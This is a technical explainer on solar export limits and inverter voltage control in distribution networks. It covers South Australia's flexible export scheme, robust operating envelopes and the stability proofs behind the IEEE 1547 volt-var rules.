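Some of these changes, such as a lower starting voltage, make the street safer. Using hourly averages only hides short peaks, and leaving out the wires to the homes hides part of the voltage rise. An error of 2 V in the starting voltage, less than 1% of the supply voltage, can change the estimate from 33% to 6% or 74%. Such effects also occur on a larger scale. Modelling changes were the main reason that the share of line sections without load capacity on PG&E's maps fell by 40 percentage points.

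### Who will install solar panels?

A planner's assumption about which homes will have installations is harder to check than a voltage or a cable. In the original example, every set of three homes was equally likely, and the calculated risk of breaking the limit was 33%. With the same cable and number of installations, the risk is 0% if the planner assumes that all three will be among the five homes nearest the transformer, and 100% if they will be among the five farthest.

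Running more simulations does not solve this problem, because it reduces only the sampling error and does not test the planner's assumption. With 10,000 random draws, the standard error of the 33% estimate is only about half a percentage point. But if a builder puts a group of new solar homes at the end of the street, the true risk could be 100%.

Past adoption is an imperfect guide to future adoption because prices and subsidies change, as Australia's rush to install home batteries showed. A planner can test several distributions and use the highest risk among them, but the result depends on whether one of them is close to what happens. Calculating the worst-case capacity doesn't require a forecast of who will install panels, but on this street it would let only one home in ten export 5 kW.

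## South Australia's flexible export limits

Under a dynamic operating envelope, the network operator recalculates how much each home may import or export as conditions change. This avoids the waste of a fixed export limit, which has to suit the worst hour of the year. SA Power Networks, South Australia's only electricity distributor, began offering households this kind of limit on solar exports in September 2021 and now offers it across the state.

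During the initial trial, customers could almost always export as much as their inverters allowed. But the company calculates the limits from estimates. Researchers have also found that limits can be safe when every home exports the maximum allowed but unsafe when some homes export less.

### The choice for households

Most South Australian households used to get a fixed export limit of 5 kW per phase, wherever they lived. SA Power Networks' modelling showed that the network could support only 1.5 kW per customer in the long run if limits stayed fixed, according to *Flexible Exports for solar PV* (2023), its final report on the trial of flexible limits.

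SA Power Networks' *Solar Flexible Exports* sets out the current terms. Anyone who installs or upgrades solar panels chooses between a fixed limit of 1.5 kW per phase and a flexible limit that can rise to 10 kW per phase. The flexible limit normally stays at or above 1.5 kW. On single-wire rural lines, and at a few other properties with little capacity, the fixed limit and the flexible minimum are both zero.

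Existing customers keep their old limits, so many homes may still export 5 kW at any time. The scheme therefore controls only part of the solar power on a street, and the company has to estimate the rest.

### From weather data to a limit

During daylight, the company's software repeats the same calculation every 15 minutes for more than 75,000 transformers:

1. Use weather data to estimate each customer's consumption and solar output for the coming period.
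2. Add up the estimates for each transformer.
3. Compare the total with the most power that can flow back through the transformer before the voltage at some home is likely to be too high.
4. Divide the remaining capacity equally among the transformer's flexible customers.
5. Send each customer's equipment a schedule of limits.

The third step needs a network model, but the company has few measurements of its low-voltage wires. Its engineers modelled a set of typical networks and worked out a reverse-flow limit for each. They sorted the other transformers into categories by features such as line length and construction, and gave each a limit based on its category. A transformer with most of its solar homes on one phase could therefore get the same limit as one with its solar homes spread evenly across phases.

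If H is the remaining capacity in kW, n is the number of flexible customers and S is the capacity of a single-phase home's solar system, a simplified version of the fourth step is

limit = min(S, 10, max(1.5, H/n))

Suppose ten homes share 50 kW. Each first gets 5 kW, but three of them have 3 kW systems and leave 6 kW unused. The software repeats the division to share this among the other seven homes, raising their limit to 5.9 kW. If the network had room for only 10 kW, an equal share would be 1 kW, but the minimum guaranteed to customers would still let the ten homes export up to 15 kW in total, which could exceed the network's capacity.

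The inverter receives the schedule over the internet in a standard format, either directly or through a small gateway device or the manufacturer's servers. The limit applies to the whole site, so a home that generates 8 kW and uses 3 kW complies with a 5 kW limit. If exports would exceed the limit, the inverter reduces its solar output.

### When communication fails

An inverter that stops receiving limits falls back to an export limit of 1.5 kW. This protects the network from high voltage and gives the customer a reason to maintain a reliable internet connection. During the trial, a faulty weather reading stopped the software from calculating new limits. It had already issued limits for up to an hour ahead, and when these ran out, homes without a manual setting returned to 1.5 kW until the software recovered.

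Inverters in the trial waited 30 minutes after losing contact before falling back. For the permanent scheme, SA Power Networks planned to extend the wait to four hours, so that a short internet fault would not reduce customers' exports. The longer wait weakens the safeguard, because an inverter that loses contact at 9 a.m. might not reduce its exports until 1 p.m., when the voltage could already be too high.

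### The trial with AusNet

SA Power Networks ran the trial with AusNet, a distributor in the neighbouring state of Victoria, between September 2021 and mid-2023. The two companies used the same communication system but calculated their limits differently.

| | SA Power Networks | AusNet |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | New and upgraded systems in selected congested areas | 32 homes, mostly with a previous limit of zero |
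| Flexible limit | 1.5 to 10 kW per phase | Up to 5 kW |
| Main data | Weather, estimated loads and typical networks | Smart-meter measurements |
| Recalculation | Every 15 minutes | Weekly, with a separate limit for each hour of the day |
| Share of time at full export | 99.4% | About 25% |
| Five-minute periods in which homes obeyed the limit | More than 99.97% | 98.6%, or 99.96% without one faulty site |

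A customer has full export when their export limit equals the scheme's maximum or the capacity of their own system. Before the trial, SA Power Networks forecast that customers would have full export 98% of the time. The measured average was 99.4%.

The figure is high partly because few homes were competing for capacity. Of 1,222 applicants in the eligible areas, about 440 (36%) chose the flexible limit. AusNet's results were much lower because it had recruited customers in the most congested parts of its network.

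Communication problems may also have reduced what homes could export. The calculation software worked for 99.6% of daylight hours, and the server that sent out the limits was available 97.8% of the time. But the inverters could communicate for only 89.3% of the daylight hours in which the software was running. Some of the missing time was early or late in the day, when there was too little sun to start the inverters. Still, the 99.4% is probably a better description of the limits the company issued than of what every home could export.

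The benefit to customers was nevertheless large. Over four days in March, one home with an 8.2 kW system exported 175 kWh. With a fixed limit of 1.5 kW, it would have exported 56 kWh.

### Voltage during the trial

High voltage was the only network problem that led the South Australian software to reduce export limits; it never had to reduce them to protect equipment from overheating. More than 99.5% of the inverters' daylight voltage readings were below 258 V, the level the company used as its threshold. The legal maximum at the customer's connection is 253 V, but the company assumed that the wires between the connection and the inverter add 2%, or about 5 V.

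That allowance is too generous when a home exports little. If 5 V is right for a home exporting 10 kW, the rise is only about 0.8 V at 1.5 kW. A reading of 257 V would then mean about 256 V at the connection, which is above the legal maximum, but the reading would still count as acceptable.

Many of the high readings came from one week in November 2022, when South Australia lost its main connection to Victoria. At AEMO's request, the company raised voltages to reduce solar output. It also set flexible limits to zero on three days, overriding the usual minimum. Outside that week, inverters recorded more than 258 V only 20 times while their exports were unrestricted. The state has separate arrangements for emergency solar shutdown, which the company tests annually (Heynes, 2026, *SA Power Networks to test emergency solar shutdown capability across South Australia*).

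AusNet found no voltage violations at its customers' connections and concluded that its method might be too cautious, but a trial of 32 homes was unlikely to reveal rare failures. It also warned that weekly updates would miss sudden changes in the behaviour of customers, including neighbours outside the trial. A family that goes on holiday, for example, stops using its own solar power and exports more.

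### The scheme since 2023

Flexible limits became a standard offer in July 2023, when the state began requiring almost all new exporting solar systems to be able to receive them. In the first two months, about 85% of eligible customers chose the flexible limit. A shortage of compatible inverters had held back the trial, and some installers had not mentioned the option. In a survey of ten customers with the fixed limit, eight had not known about the flexible one, and six then switched.

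*Solar Flexible Exports* directs installers to a tool that shows past limits in a customer's area, but gives no statewide figure to compare with the trial's 99.4%. As more customers join, SA Power Networks expects export capacity to decline gradually for most customers but drop by a large amount for a small group.

Incorrect installation is another problem. Early checks of home energy systems in general found that only 60% were correctly installed and configured. AusNet learned that some installers ignored export limits. SA Power Networks now warns solar retailers if fewer than 90% of their systems comply, and after three warnings it blocks them from applying for new connections. The share of retailers that met the target rose from 16.5% to 84% by August 2023. However, compliance at first mainly meant that installers had completed the required records, and checks on whether homes obeyed their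 export limits were to come later.

### Full network models and meter data

Operators can calculate limits from a full network model, from measurements or from both. A 2025 report for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes four methods from earlier research (Geth, Lucas and colleagues, *Four-Wire-OPF-Based DOE Quantification Incorporating Volt-var/Watt Response*).

The most accurate of the four methods uses a full network model. It first gives each flexible home a high export limit, such as 10 kW, and runs a power flow. If any voltage or current is out of range, it lowers every home's limit by 1 kW and runs the power flow again. It also needs forecasts of the voltage at the start of the street and of the other customers' demand.

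The simplest method measures only the power through the transformer and shares out its spare capacity. It prevents the transformer from overloading but ignores voltage. Voltage caused every network restriction in the South Australian trial, so this method would not have detected the problem there.

The other two methods add measurements from a critical customer, the home whose voltage is likely to go out of range first. One uses past readings to estimate how that home's voltage changes with its own power. The other uses the total power through the transformer to estimate the transformer's voltage and the voltage difference between the transformer and the home. If the operator picks the wrong home, another home's voltage can exceed the limit undetected.

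Methods based on measurements are easier to set up than network models and avoid the errors that wrong phase labels and missing cables cause in them. But past readings may not cover future conditions. A home that has never been allowed to export provides no data about what happens when it exports 5 kW. AusNet therefore raised limits gradually and checked the voltage each time. It considered its method suitable only while fewer than about 30% of customers had flexible limits. Geth and colleagues still prefer physical models, but they acknowledge that most distributors do not yet have accurate ones.

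### When unused capacity makes a limit unsafe

All four methods usually test the case in which every flexible home exports at its limit. This test is enough only if exporting less is always safer, which may not be true when homes are on different phases.

Suppose two homes are at the end of a street cable, one on phase A and one on phase B. As in the earlier neutral-shift example, exporting 5 kW raises the voltage on a home's own phase by 8.7 V and lowers it on each of the other phases by 2.2 V. The voltage is 246 V before either home exports, and the maximum allowed is 253 V. The operator gives each home an export limit of 5 kW.

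| Home on phase B | Voltage at the home on phase A, which exports 5 kW |
|---|---|
| Exports 5 kW | 252.5 V |
| Exports 2.5 kW | 253.6 V |
| Exports nothing | 254.7 V |
| Draws 5 kW | 256.9 V |

The limits are safe if both homes export as much as they are allowed. But if the home on phase B stops exporting and starts charging a car, the voltage at the home on phase A becomes too high, even though both homes have obeyed their limits. The home on phase A relies on its neighbour's exports to lower its voltage, and the neighbour is not required to export.

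Magnetic coupling between the wires can have a similar effect, including on medium-voltage lines.

### The robust formulation of July 2026

In July 2026, de Carvalho, Capitanescu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Operating Envelopes in Unbalanced Three-Phase Distribution Systems*, published a way to calculate limits that are safe over their whole range. Let K_ij be the change in voltage at home i for each kilowatt that home j exports, let p_j be home j's limit, and let h_i be how far the voltage at home i can safely rise. A conventional linear calculation requires

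Σ K_ij p_j ≤ h_i for every home i

This counts on every home with a negative K_ij to export fully and hold the voltage down. The robust version ignores that help:

Σ max(K_ij, 0) p_j ≤ h_i for every home i

The lower voltage limit has a matching condition that counts only the negative terms. Each sum is the worst case across all combinations of exports, so one calculation covers them all.

For the two homes, K is 1.739 V per kW for a home's own export and −0.435 V per kW for the other home's, and the voltage may rise by up to 7 V. The conventional calculation allows each home 7 / (1.739 − 0.435), or 5.4 kW. The robust calculation allows 7 / 1.739, or 4.0 kW, which is 25% less.

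De Carvalho and colleagues tested the method on a two-node medium-voltage feeder and on a model of a Belgian street with 15 homes. They used a linear model and the full nonlinear power flow equations.

| Feeder and model | Conventional total export limit | Robust total export limit | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two nodes, linear | 1,314 kW | 636 kW | 52% |
| Two nodes, nonlinear | 1,307 kW | 599 kW | 54% |
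| Belgian street, linear | 107.5 kW | 79.6 kW | 26% |
| Belgian street, nonlinear | 111.2 kW | 56.2 kW | 49% |

On the Belgian street, the nonlinear version cuts the average export limit from 7.4 to 3.7 kW per home. Actual exports would fall by less, because homes do not always export as much as their limits allow.

The researchers then simulated voltages for import limits, where the danger is low voltage. They let the homes on two phases draw as much as their limits allowed while those on the third drew no extra power. The conventional nonlinear limits led to 12 voltage violations, with a lowest voltage of 0.858 p.u. against a minimum of 0.90. The robust nonlinear limits led to none. The robust linear limits still led to ten slight violations because the linear equations are only approximate.

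The nonlinear version is not proven to cover every case. Its algorithm solves the problem for seven patterns and keeps the most cautious limits. In each pattern, the homes on one, two or all three phases use their full limits and the rest use none. De Carvalho and colleagues acknowledge that some other combination could be worse. The linear version covers every combination, but only in the linear model.

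Both versions treat ordinary household consumption as known. If the home on phase B could draw up to 5 kW as well as export, the safe export limit for the home on phase A would fall from 4.0 to 2.8 kW. A guarantee for the whole street therefore requires a limit on imports too, or at least an assumed maximum.

### CSIRO's tests on a suburban network

Geth and colleagues tested how limits respond to changing conditions, using a detailed model of a real Australian suburb. They chose the suburb's most voltage-constrained street network, which has 123 customers, and varied the transformer voltage, the household load, the share of homes with solar panels and how inverters respond to voltage. Each calculation took less than five seconds.

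Export limits fell when the transformer voltage rose, because less room remained below the maximum voltage. They also fell when household load dropped, because load lowers the voltage. An operator that overestimates load or underestimates the transformer voltage will therefore set its limits too high. Adding solar homes reduced the average limit per home but increased the street's total exports.

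Export limits were higher when the calculation included the inverters' automatic response to high voltage, which is to absorb reactive power and, if necessary, cut their output. In a difficult case with high voltage, low load and many solar homes, including this response made the following difference.

| How the operator shares capacity | Total without inverter response | Total with inverter response |
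|---|---|---|
| Equal limit for every solar home | 71 kW | 101 kW |
| Highest total export | 224 kW | 250 kW |
| Proportional fairness | 218 kW | 245 kW |

An operator that counts on this response gives up a safety margin, so it needs to know that installers have enabled it.

The model's wires come from a real network's maps, but the researchers assigned homes to phases A, B and C in rotation and did not check the model against measured voltages. The directions of these effects are reliable, but limits could be quite different on a real street with homes spread unevenly across the phases.

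### Sharing capacity fairly

South Australia's rule of equal limits is easy to explain, but it can waste a lot of solar power because the most constrained home sets the limit for everyone. In one difficult case, Geth and colleagues found that an equal limit of 1.07 kW per home sent 46.6 kW back through the transformer. Maximising total exports raised this to 220 kW, but one home could export nothing and many others got less than 1.07 kW.

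Proportional fairness is a compromise that maximises the sum of the logarithms of the homes' exports. Going from 1 to 2 kW then counts as much as going from 4 to 8 kW, so the calculation avoids leaving any home with almost nothing. In the same case, this method sent back 215.6 kW, nearly the maximum, and only four homes got slightly less than the equal limit.

*Voltage Sensitivity-Based Fair Allocation of Operating Envelopes in Distribution Networks* (Zabihi, Vassallo and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving more capacity to homes that affect voltage less. A home whose power changes the network's voltages twice as much as another's on the same phase gets half as much room to change its output. This method was nearly six times faster to compute than one that repeatedly raises the smallest allocation, but it gives homes near the transformer an unearned advantage.

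Zabihi and colleagues also limit voltage unbalance, which can increase losses and harm three-phase equipment such as motors. To measure it, they split the three voltages into a balanced set that rotates in the normal direction and another that rotates backwards, then divide the size of the backward set by that of the normal one. A typical maximum is 2%. When only the home on phase A exports 5 kW in the two-home example, unbalance is about 0.6%, which is acceptable even though one voltage is too high. On other feeders, limits on voltage and current alone may allow too much unbalance.

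Geth and colleagues add that no sharing rule makes an unnecessary restriction fair. If an operator limits every home to 2 kW when the network could have taken 3 kW from each, it treats them equally but cuts their exports unnecessarily. Large safety margins and poor records can both cause this.

### A safety guarantee or a planning guide

Envelopes are attractive for guaranteeing safety because they turn a network-wide problem into one limit per home. If an operator can prove that every combination of power flows within the limits is safe, each inverter only has to obey its own limit, whatever the household does. It is also much easier to test whether an inverter obeys its limit than to test a controller that manages a whole street.

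This independence lowers the safe export limit. In the two-home example, both homes could safely export 5.4 kW if a controller made sure they always did so together. Without coordination, the safe limit is 4.0 kW.

The other view is that envelopes are a planning guide. Quessongo, Gebbran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk Assessment of Fair Multi-Period Dynamic Operating Envelopes under Uncertainty* that envelopes are not meant to prevent every voltage violation, because limits that did so would be far too conservative. They suggest measuring the frequency, severity and duration of violations so that an operator can choose an acceptable level of risk.

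They tested this in simulations of a balanced 33-node feeder with solar panels, wind turbines and batteries. One test covered 1,000 days in which six kinds of conditions were equally likely, and another covered 1,000 days weighted towards the most difficult conditions. No voltage went out of range in either test. With no violations in 1,000 independent days, violations would probably occur on fewer than 0.3% of days, provided that the simulated conditions are realistic.

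However, the simulation could also order emergency cuts in demand, which a count of voltage violations alone would not reveal. It needed these cuts on 32.8% of days in the first test and 73.2% in the second, mainly in the evenings and at other times of high demand and little renewable power, when export limits cannot help.

The study also found that limits designed to be fair can have unfair results. In an earlier set of 600 simulated days, these limits wasted 7.96 MWh of renewable energy a day, compared with 5.92 MWh for limits that ignored fairness. They also spread the losses less evenly, with a Gini coefficient of 0.41 compared with 0.19, where zero means everyone loses the same share.

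South Australia's scheme gives each home a separate limit, as a guarantee would require, but it works as a planning guide. It relies on estimated loads and typical networks, and it does not further restrict homes with older connections. Even robust limits would need better information. For example, if the starting voltage in the two-home example were 248 V, not the assumed 246 V, the robust limit of 4.0 kW would allow the voltage to reach 255 V.

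Inverters in the scheme already report their voltages every five minutes. AusNet has suggested feeding such readings back into the calculation, which would let an operator lower the limits soon after an estimate proved wrong. This would shorten violations but could not prevent them all.

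## The IEEE 1547 rules for inverter voltage response

An inverter can also respond to high voltage within seconds, without instructions from the network operator. In the United States, the IEEE 1547 standard specifies how inverters must be able to do this. Engineers have proved that the response settles if it is not too strong for the network, but the voltage can still settle above its permitted limit. The proof also assumes a simplified network model and correct settings in every inverter.

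### What the standard requires

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, publishes the standard. The 2003 edition prohibited small generators from regulating voltage, but the 2018 edition requires all of them to be able to do so, according to *An Overview of Issues Related to IEEE Std 1547-2018 Requirements* (Narang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2021).

Volt-var response changes an inverter's reactive power according to the voltage it measures. *Optimal Design of Volt/VAR Control Rules for Inverter-Interfaced Distributed Energy Resources* (Murzakhanov, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) lists default settings under which the inverter exchanges no reactive power between 0.98 and 1.02 p.u. The inverter absorbs more reactive power as the voltage rises above that range and injects more as the voltage falls below it.

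Volt-watt response limits active power at higher voltages. An inverter must stay on its volt-var curve, but it only has to stay on or below its volt-watt curve.

| Default setting | Volt-var (high voltage) | Volt-watt |
|---|---|---|
| Response starts at | 1.02 p.u. | 1.06 p.u. |
| Response is complete at | 1.08 p.u. | 1.10 p.u. |
| Complete response | Absorbs reactive power equal to 44% of rating | Limits output to 20% of rating or less |
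| Response time | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |

*Mapping to IEEE Std 1547-2018* defines the volt-var response time as the time an inverter takes to get 90% of the way to a new target.

The IEEE 1547 voltage-response rules specify what inverters must be able to do. By default, a compliant inverter exchanges no reactive power, and the utility or state regulator decides which responses to switch on. Most choose the same settings for a whole service territory, although feeders differ. In simulations that Narang and colleagues describe, volt-var control allowed far more solar power on one feeder than a fixed ratio of reactive to active power did, but less on two others.

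In February 2020, the national association of state utility regulators urged its members to adopt IEEE 1547-2018. Certified products took longer to arrive, and IEEE warned that requiring them before April 2023 could prevent uncertified inverters from connecting. *Adoption of IEEE 1547-2018 smart inverter standard growing in U.S.* (Nadeau, 2024) reports that by June 2024, seven states had set a date after which new applications must use certified inverters: California, Maryland, Massachusetts, Minnesota, New Mexico, Oregon and Pennsylvania.

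Volt-var is not necessarily switched on after such a date. Hawaiian Electric was the first utility to require it for all new devices. Holy Cross Energy (2022), a Colorado utility, also requires it, with a 5-second response time and its own curve. A revision of the standard was under way in April 2026 and was authorised until the end of the year, according to IEEE's *Project Authorization Requests (PARs)*.

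### When the response settles

An inverter that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage it measures, which then tells it to absorb less. If it overcorrects each time, the voltage swings up and down. A linear model shows when this happens:

v = ṽ + Xq

Here v is the voltage at the inverter in p.u., and ṽ is what that voltage would be without the inverter's reactive power. The reactive power q is expressed as a fraction of the inverter's rating and is negative when the inverter absorbs it. The sensitivity X is the change in voltage when q changes by the full rating.

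Suppose the inverter sets its reactive power according to the last voltage it measured. On the sloping part of the curve above 1.02 p.u., the next setting is

q_next = −α(v − 1.02) = −α(ṽ + Xq − 1.02)

where α is the slope, 0.44/0.06 or about 7.3 by default. Let q\* be the setting that reproduces itself. Subtracting its equation from the one above gives

q_next − q\* = −αX(q − q\*)

Each update therefore multiplies the distance from q\* by αX and reverses its direction. The distance shrinks to zero if αX is below 1.

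For a 5 MW solar farm on a 12.47 kV line with a reactance of 3.1 ohms, X is 0.10 and αX is 0.73. If the reactance is 4.7 ohms, X is 0.15 and αX is 1.1. The table shows the voltage at the farm after each update, assuming the voltage would be 1.06 p.u. without the response.

| Update | X = 0.10 | X = 0.15 | X = 0.15, with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.060 | 1.060 | 1.060 |
| 1 | 1.031 | 1.016 | 1.038 |
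| 2 | 1.052 | 1.060 | 1.039 |
| 3 | 1.036 | 1.016 | 1.039 |
| 4 | 1.048 | 1.060 | 1.039 |
| Eventually | 1.043 | Never settles | 1.039 |

In the middle case, the first correction brings the voltage into the range where the inverter does nothing. The inverter then stops absorbing, so the voltage returns to 1.06 p.u. and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

In the last column, the inverter averages each new setting equally with the previous one. This multiplies the distance from q\* by (1 − αX)/2, which is only −0.05, so the voltage settles almost at once. If the new setting has weight γ instead of one half, the response settles when

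0 < γ < 2 / (1 + αX)

Equal averaging therefore works for any αX below 3.

### Many inverters on one feeder

With many inverters, v, ṽ and q become lists, and X becomes a matrix. Each entry X_ij depends on the reactance of the lines that inverters i and j both use on the way to the substation. Zhou, Farivar and colleagues (2018), in *Reverse and Forward Engineering of Local Voltage Control in Distribution Networks*, proved that the whole feeder settles if

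σ_max(AX) < 1

where A is a diagonal matrix of the steepest slope of each inverter's curve, and σ_max is the largest singular value, the most by which a matrix can stretch any list of numbers. The proof has three steps:

1. Take any two lists of reactive power settings, q and q′. The voltages they produce differ by X(q − q′).
2. No curve is steeper than its entry in A, so the next settings differ by at most σ_max(AX) times the original difference. Limiting each setting to what the inverter can deliver never increases the difference.
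3. If that factor is below 1, every update brings the two lists closer together. All starting points therefore lead to the same final state.

With averaging, the condition is γ < 2/(1 + λ_max(AX)), where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue.

Suppose that ten 500 kW inverters replace the 5 MW solar farm on the 3.1 ohm line. Each has a sensitivity of 0.01, so αX for each one alone is 0.07. But every entry in the matrix X is 0.01, so σ_max(AX) is ten times as large, or 0.73. Five more inverters would raise it to 1.1. An installer who checked each inverter separately would miss the problem, because each individual value would still be 0.07.

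Murzakhanov and colleagues replace the singular-value test with a simpler one that requires every row and every column of AX to add up to less than 1. Earlier papers had checked only the rows, but in a two-inverter counterexample, the row sums can be just below 1 while the singular value is just above 1.

The low reactance of a street cable makes volt-var less likely to oscillate but also less useful. The home in the earlier examples has a 5 kW inverter, with 0.4 ohms of resistance and 0.1 ohms of reactance on its path. Its αX is 0.07.

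Volt-watt response is a greater concern there. Its default curve has a slope of at least 20, and it acts through the resistance. For the same home, the slope times the sensitivity is at least 0.76, and a second home sharing the whole path on the same phase would double this. The 10-second response time smooths the changes much as averaging does. *Lyapunov Stability of Smart Inverters Using Linearized DistFlow Approximation* (2020) analyses both responses together and also obtains stability by limiting the curves' slopes.

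### Testing the assumptions

The linear model ignores losses, which Zhou and colleagues estimate typically causes an error of about 1%. They estimate that the model's other simplification adds at most 0.25% when the voltage is 5% from nominal. These errors are small, but they weaken the theorem. A response that always settles in the linear model is certain to settle in the nonlinear one only if it starts close enough to the final state, and the theorem does not show how close.

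The sensitivity matrix X comes from the utility's records of lines and connections. At an αX of 0.73, the true reactance could be 36% higher than recorded before the condition failed. That margin comfortably covers an error in cable data, but perhaps not a change of route. The condition would fail as soon as a crew switched the solar farm from a supply path with 3.1 ohms to one with 4.7 ohms. Murzakhanov and colleagues add a margin by requiring σ_max(AX) ≤ 1 − ε, where the designer chooses ε.

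The theorem assumes that all inverters update together and jump straight to their new settings while sunshine and demand stay constant. Real inverters move gradually, which allows a larger αX. If an inverter measures the voltage every second and gets 90% of the way to a fixed target in 5 seconds, it covers about 37% of the remaining distance each second. The averaging formula then allows an αX of up to 4.4. If the inverter measures only every 5 seconds, the limit is 1.2. The basic condition may therefore be too strict for many real inverters, by an amount that depends on their internal software.

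The permitted settings include a curve that starts responding at 1.02 p.u. and reaches its full response at 1.04 p.u. Its slope is 22, three times the default, so even a permitted setting can fail the condition. Checks in Australia have also found inverters with the wrong settings. The 7.5% error band that Mhanna and colleagues cite matters even when the settings are correct. If this means 7.5% of the inverter's rating, repeated errors in the worst pattern could keep the solar farm's voltage up to 0.028 p.u. from its expected value, even with an αX of 0.73.

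**Balanced phases.** Zhou and colleagues model one phase, or three identical ones. On a real street, reactive current in the neutral also affects homes on the other phases. Suppose the home in the earlier example absorbs 2,000 units of reactive power, and half of its path's resistance and reactance is in the neutral. Its own voltage falls by 0.9 V. At the same point on the street, the voltage falls by 1.3 V on one of the other phases and rises by 1.7 V on the third. (This ignores magnetic coupling and any local earth connection.)

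The inverter therefore affects its neighbours' voltages more than its own. With one such home on each phase, σ_max(AX) is 0.23, which is still safe but about three times the 0.07 given by a model that treats the phases separately. The contraction proof also works with a full three-phase matrix, but this requires knowing which phase each home is on. *A Chance-Constrained Optimal Design of Volt/VAR Control Rules for Distributed Energy Resources* (2023), which uses a single-phase model, points to separate stability conditions for multiphase feeders.

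The theorem assumes a fixed substation voltage and leaves out tap changers and voltage regulators, which also respond to voltage. The evidence on how these devices interact with inverters is mostly reassuring. Narang and colleagues report that, in simulations of two feeders on Oahu, Hawaii, volt-var caused fewer tap-changer operations than a fixed power factor of 0.95. In *Voltage Regulation*, Volkmann and Brucke list poor coordination with older equipment as a possible drawback of volt-var, but conclude from several utility studies that the two do not appear to conflict. Studies of particular feeders cannot rule out a conflict on others, so a proof for a feeder with tap changers would have to model the tap changers.

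### A stable voltage can still be too high

American utilities must normally keep the voltage supplied to homes between 0.95 and 1.05 p.u. Suppose the solar farm's voltage would be 1.08 p.u. without volt-var, and X is 0.10. The default curve meets the stability condition, but the voltage settles at 1.055 p.u., above the limit.

The steepest permitted curve has an equilibrium at 1.039 p.u., but the voltage would swing between about 1.036 and 1.045 p.u. without averaging. Zhou and colleagues identify this as a basic limitation of the simple rule. A steeper curve corrects the voltage better but is less certain to settle. Averaging lets an engineer choose a steep curve and still have a stable response.

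No volt-var curve can make an inverter exceed its reactive power limit. With that limit at 44% of its rating and a voltage sensitivity of 0.10, the solar farm can lower the voltage by at most 0.044 p.u. If the voltage would otherwise be above 1.094 p.u., volt-var control alone cannot bring it down to 1.05 p.u.

The default volt-watt response does not guarantee that the voltage stays within the limit either, because it starts at 1.06 p.u., which is already above the limit. Volkmann and Brucke call this response a "backstop" for high-voltage events.

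Murzakhanov and colleagues show that the final state minimises a combination of voltage deviations and a penalty for using reactive power, which may not produce the voltages an operator wants. They propose choosing separate curves for each inverter every two hours, using forecasts of sunshine and demand. *Optimal Design of Volt/VAR Control Rules of Inverters using Deep Learning* (2022) uses machine learning to choose the curves, with the stability condition as a constraint. Both methods let the inverters keep using the standard's simple curves.

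### Neural networks that keep the proof valid

A neural network can replace the curve and learn a more flexible response. But because training optimizes for performance on past data, the resulting controller may oscillate in other conditions. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, avoid this by restricting the shape of the response so that every trained controller meets the proof's condition.

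Let φ_i(v) be the reactive power that the network chooses for inverter i. For any two sets of voltages v and v′, the condition is

Σ (φ_i(v) − φ_i(v′))(v_i − v_i′) ≤ 0

If each inverter measures only its own voltage, it must never inject more reactive power when that voltage rises. If inverters share measurements, one may break this rule as long as the others compensate.

Yuan and colleagues build the condition into the controller in three steps:

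1. Divide the inverters into groups whose members can all communicate with one another.
2. Give each group an input-convex neural network, whose design ensures that its output is a convex function of the voltages whatever it learns.
3. Set each inverter's reactive power to minus the slope of that function with respect to its own voltage, adding the results if it belongs to several groups.

The slopes of a convex function always satisfy the opposite inequality, so the minus sign gives the required condition. The inverters then move a fraction ε of the way to each new setting. The response settles in the linear model if

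ε < min{1, 2 / (1 + L²‖X‖²)}

where L is the steepest response in the network and ‖X‖ is the largest singular value of X. A verifier therefore needs to check the design, L and X, and does not have to interpret what the neural network has learned.

The researchers tested the method on a model of the campus network at the University of California, San Diego, with 13 controllable solar generators. They trained the controllers to imitate optimal power flow on 22 days of data and tested them on another day, using nonlinear power flow equations. The cost in the table combines voltage deviations and power losses.

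| Controller | Cost over the day | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.38 | |
| Learned, each generator sees only its own voltage | 0.77 | 67.5% |
| Learned, all 13 share their voltages | 0.70 | 70.6% |
| Optimal power flow | 0.46 | 80.8% |

Most of the benefit came without any communication, which is encouraging for places with unreliable internet. Random errors of 1% in the voltage readings raised the cost by less than 0.5%. The best learned controller still cost about 53% more than optimal power flow. Yuan and colleagues attribute this gap partly to missing information about other parts of the network and partly to the shape restriction, which excludes some controllers that would also be stable.

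The proof also covers only balanced phases and reactive power, and it does not show that voltages stay within limits while they settle. In practice, the controller caps any setting that exceeds an inverter's capacity, but the proof leaves out this step. This omission matters when inverters share measurements, because an inverter at its limit may be unable to compensate for another.

*NEO-Grid* (Chehade and Zhu, 2025) uses one neural network to approximate the power flow, and directly calculates the state in which voltages and inverter settings agree. In simulations of a 33-node network, it regulated voltage significantly better than standard linear methods. But the inverters may not reach this state even when it exists. For example, the solar farm with a sensitivity of 0.15 has such a state at 1.039 p.u., but its voltage never settles there without averaging.

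Researchers are also using learning to set the strength of each local response, as in *Decentralized Gain Learning for Voltage Control via Local Trajectory Convolution* (2026). Learning to coordinate whole households, such as the 1,000 homes in the SAGEflex project, is a broader task because it also involves active power and people's needs.

### Who loses output

Volt-watt response reduces solar output directly. Volt-var response can also reduce it, because the standard gives reactive power priority when an inverter reaches its capacity. An inverter that absorbs reactive power equal to 44% of its rating can deliver only 90% of its rated active power. An inverter rated about 11% above the panels' maximum output avoids this loss.

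The average losses in Hawaii were small. Hawaiian Electric and the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory monitored about 30 solar sites where they expected high voltages. Narang and colleagues report that the combined loss from both responses was zero or nearly zero at most sites and exceeded 1% at only two. New wiring solved the problem at one of these. Volkmann and Brucke put the loss in Hawaii at around 0.5% during periods of high voltage. The pilot dates from 2018, so it doesn't show what happens on streets where many more homes have since installed solar panels.

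The homes that lose solar output are mainly those with the highest voltages, which are often far from the transformer or on a phase with many other solar homes. At 1.07 p.u., the default volt-watt curve limits a 5 kW inverter to 4 kW, while a neighbour at 1.055 p.u. keeps its full output. The limit has no effect when there is little sun and the inverter is producing only 3 kW. In Geth and colleagues' simulation of an Australian suburb, volt-watt response acted only at peak times and, most of the time, on only some customers.

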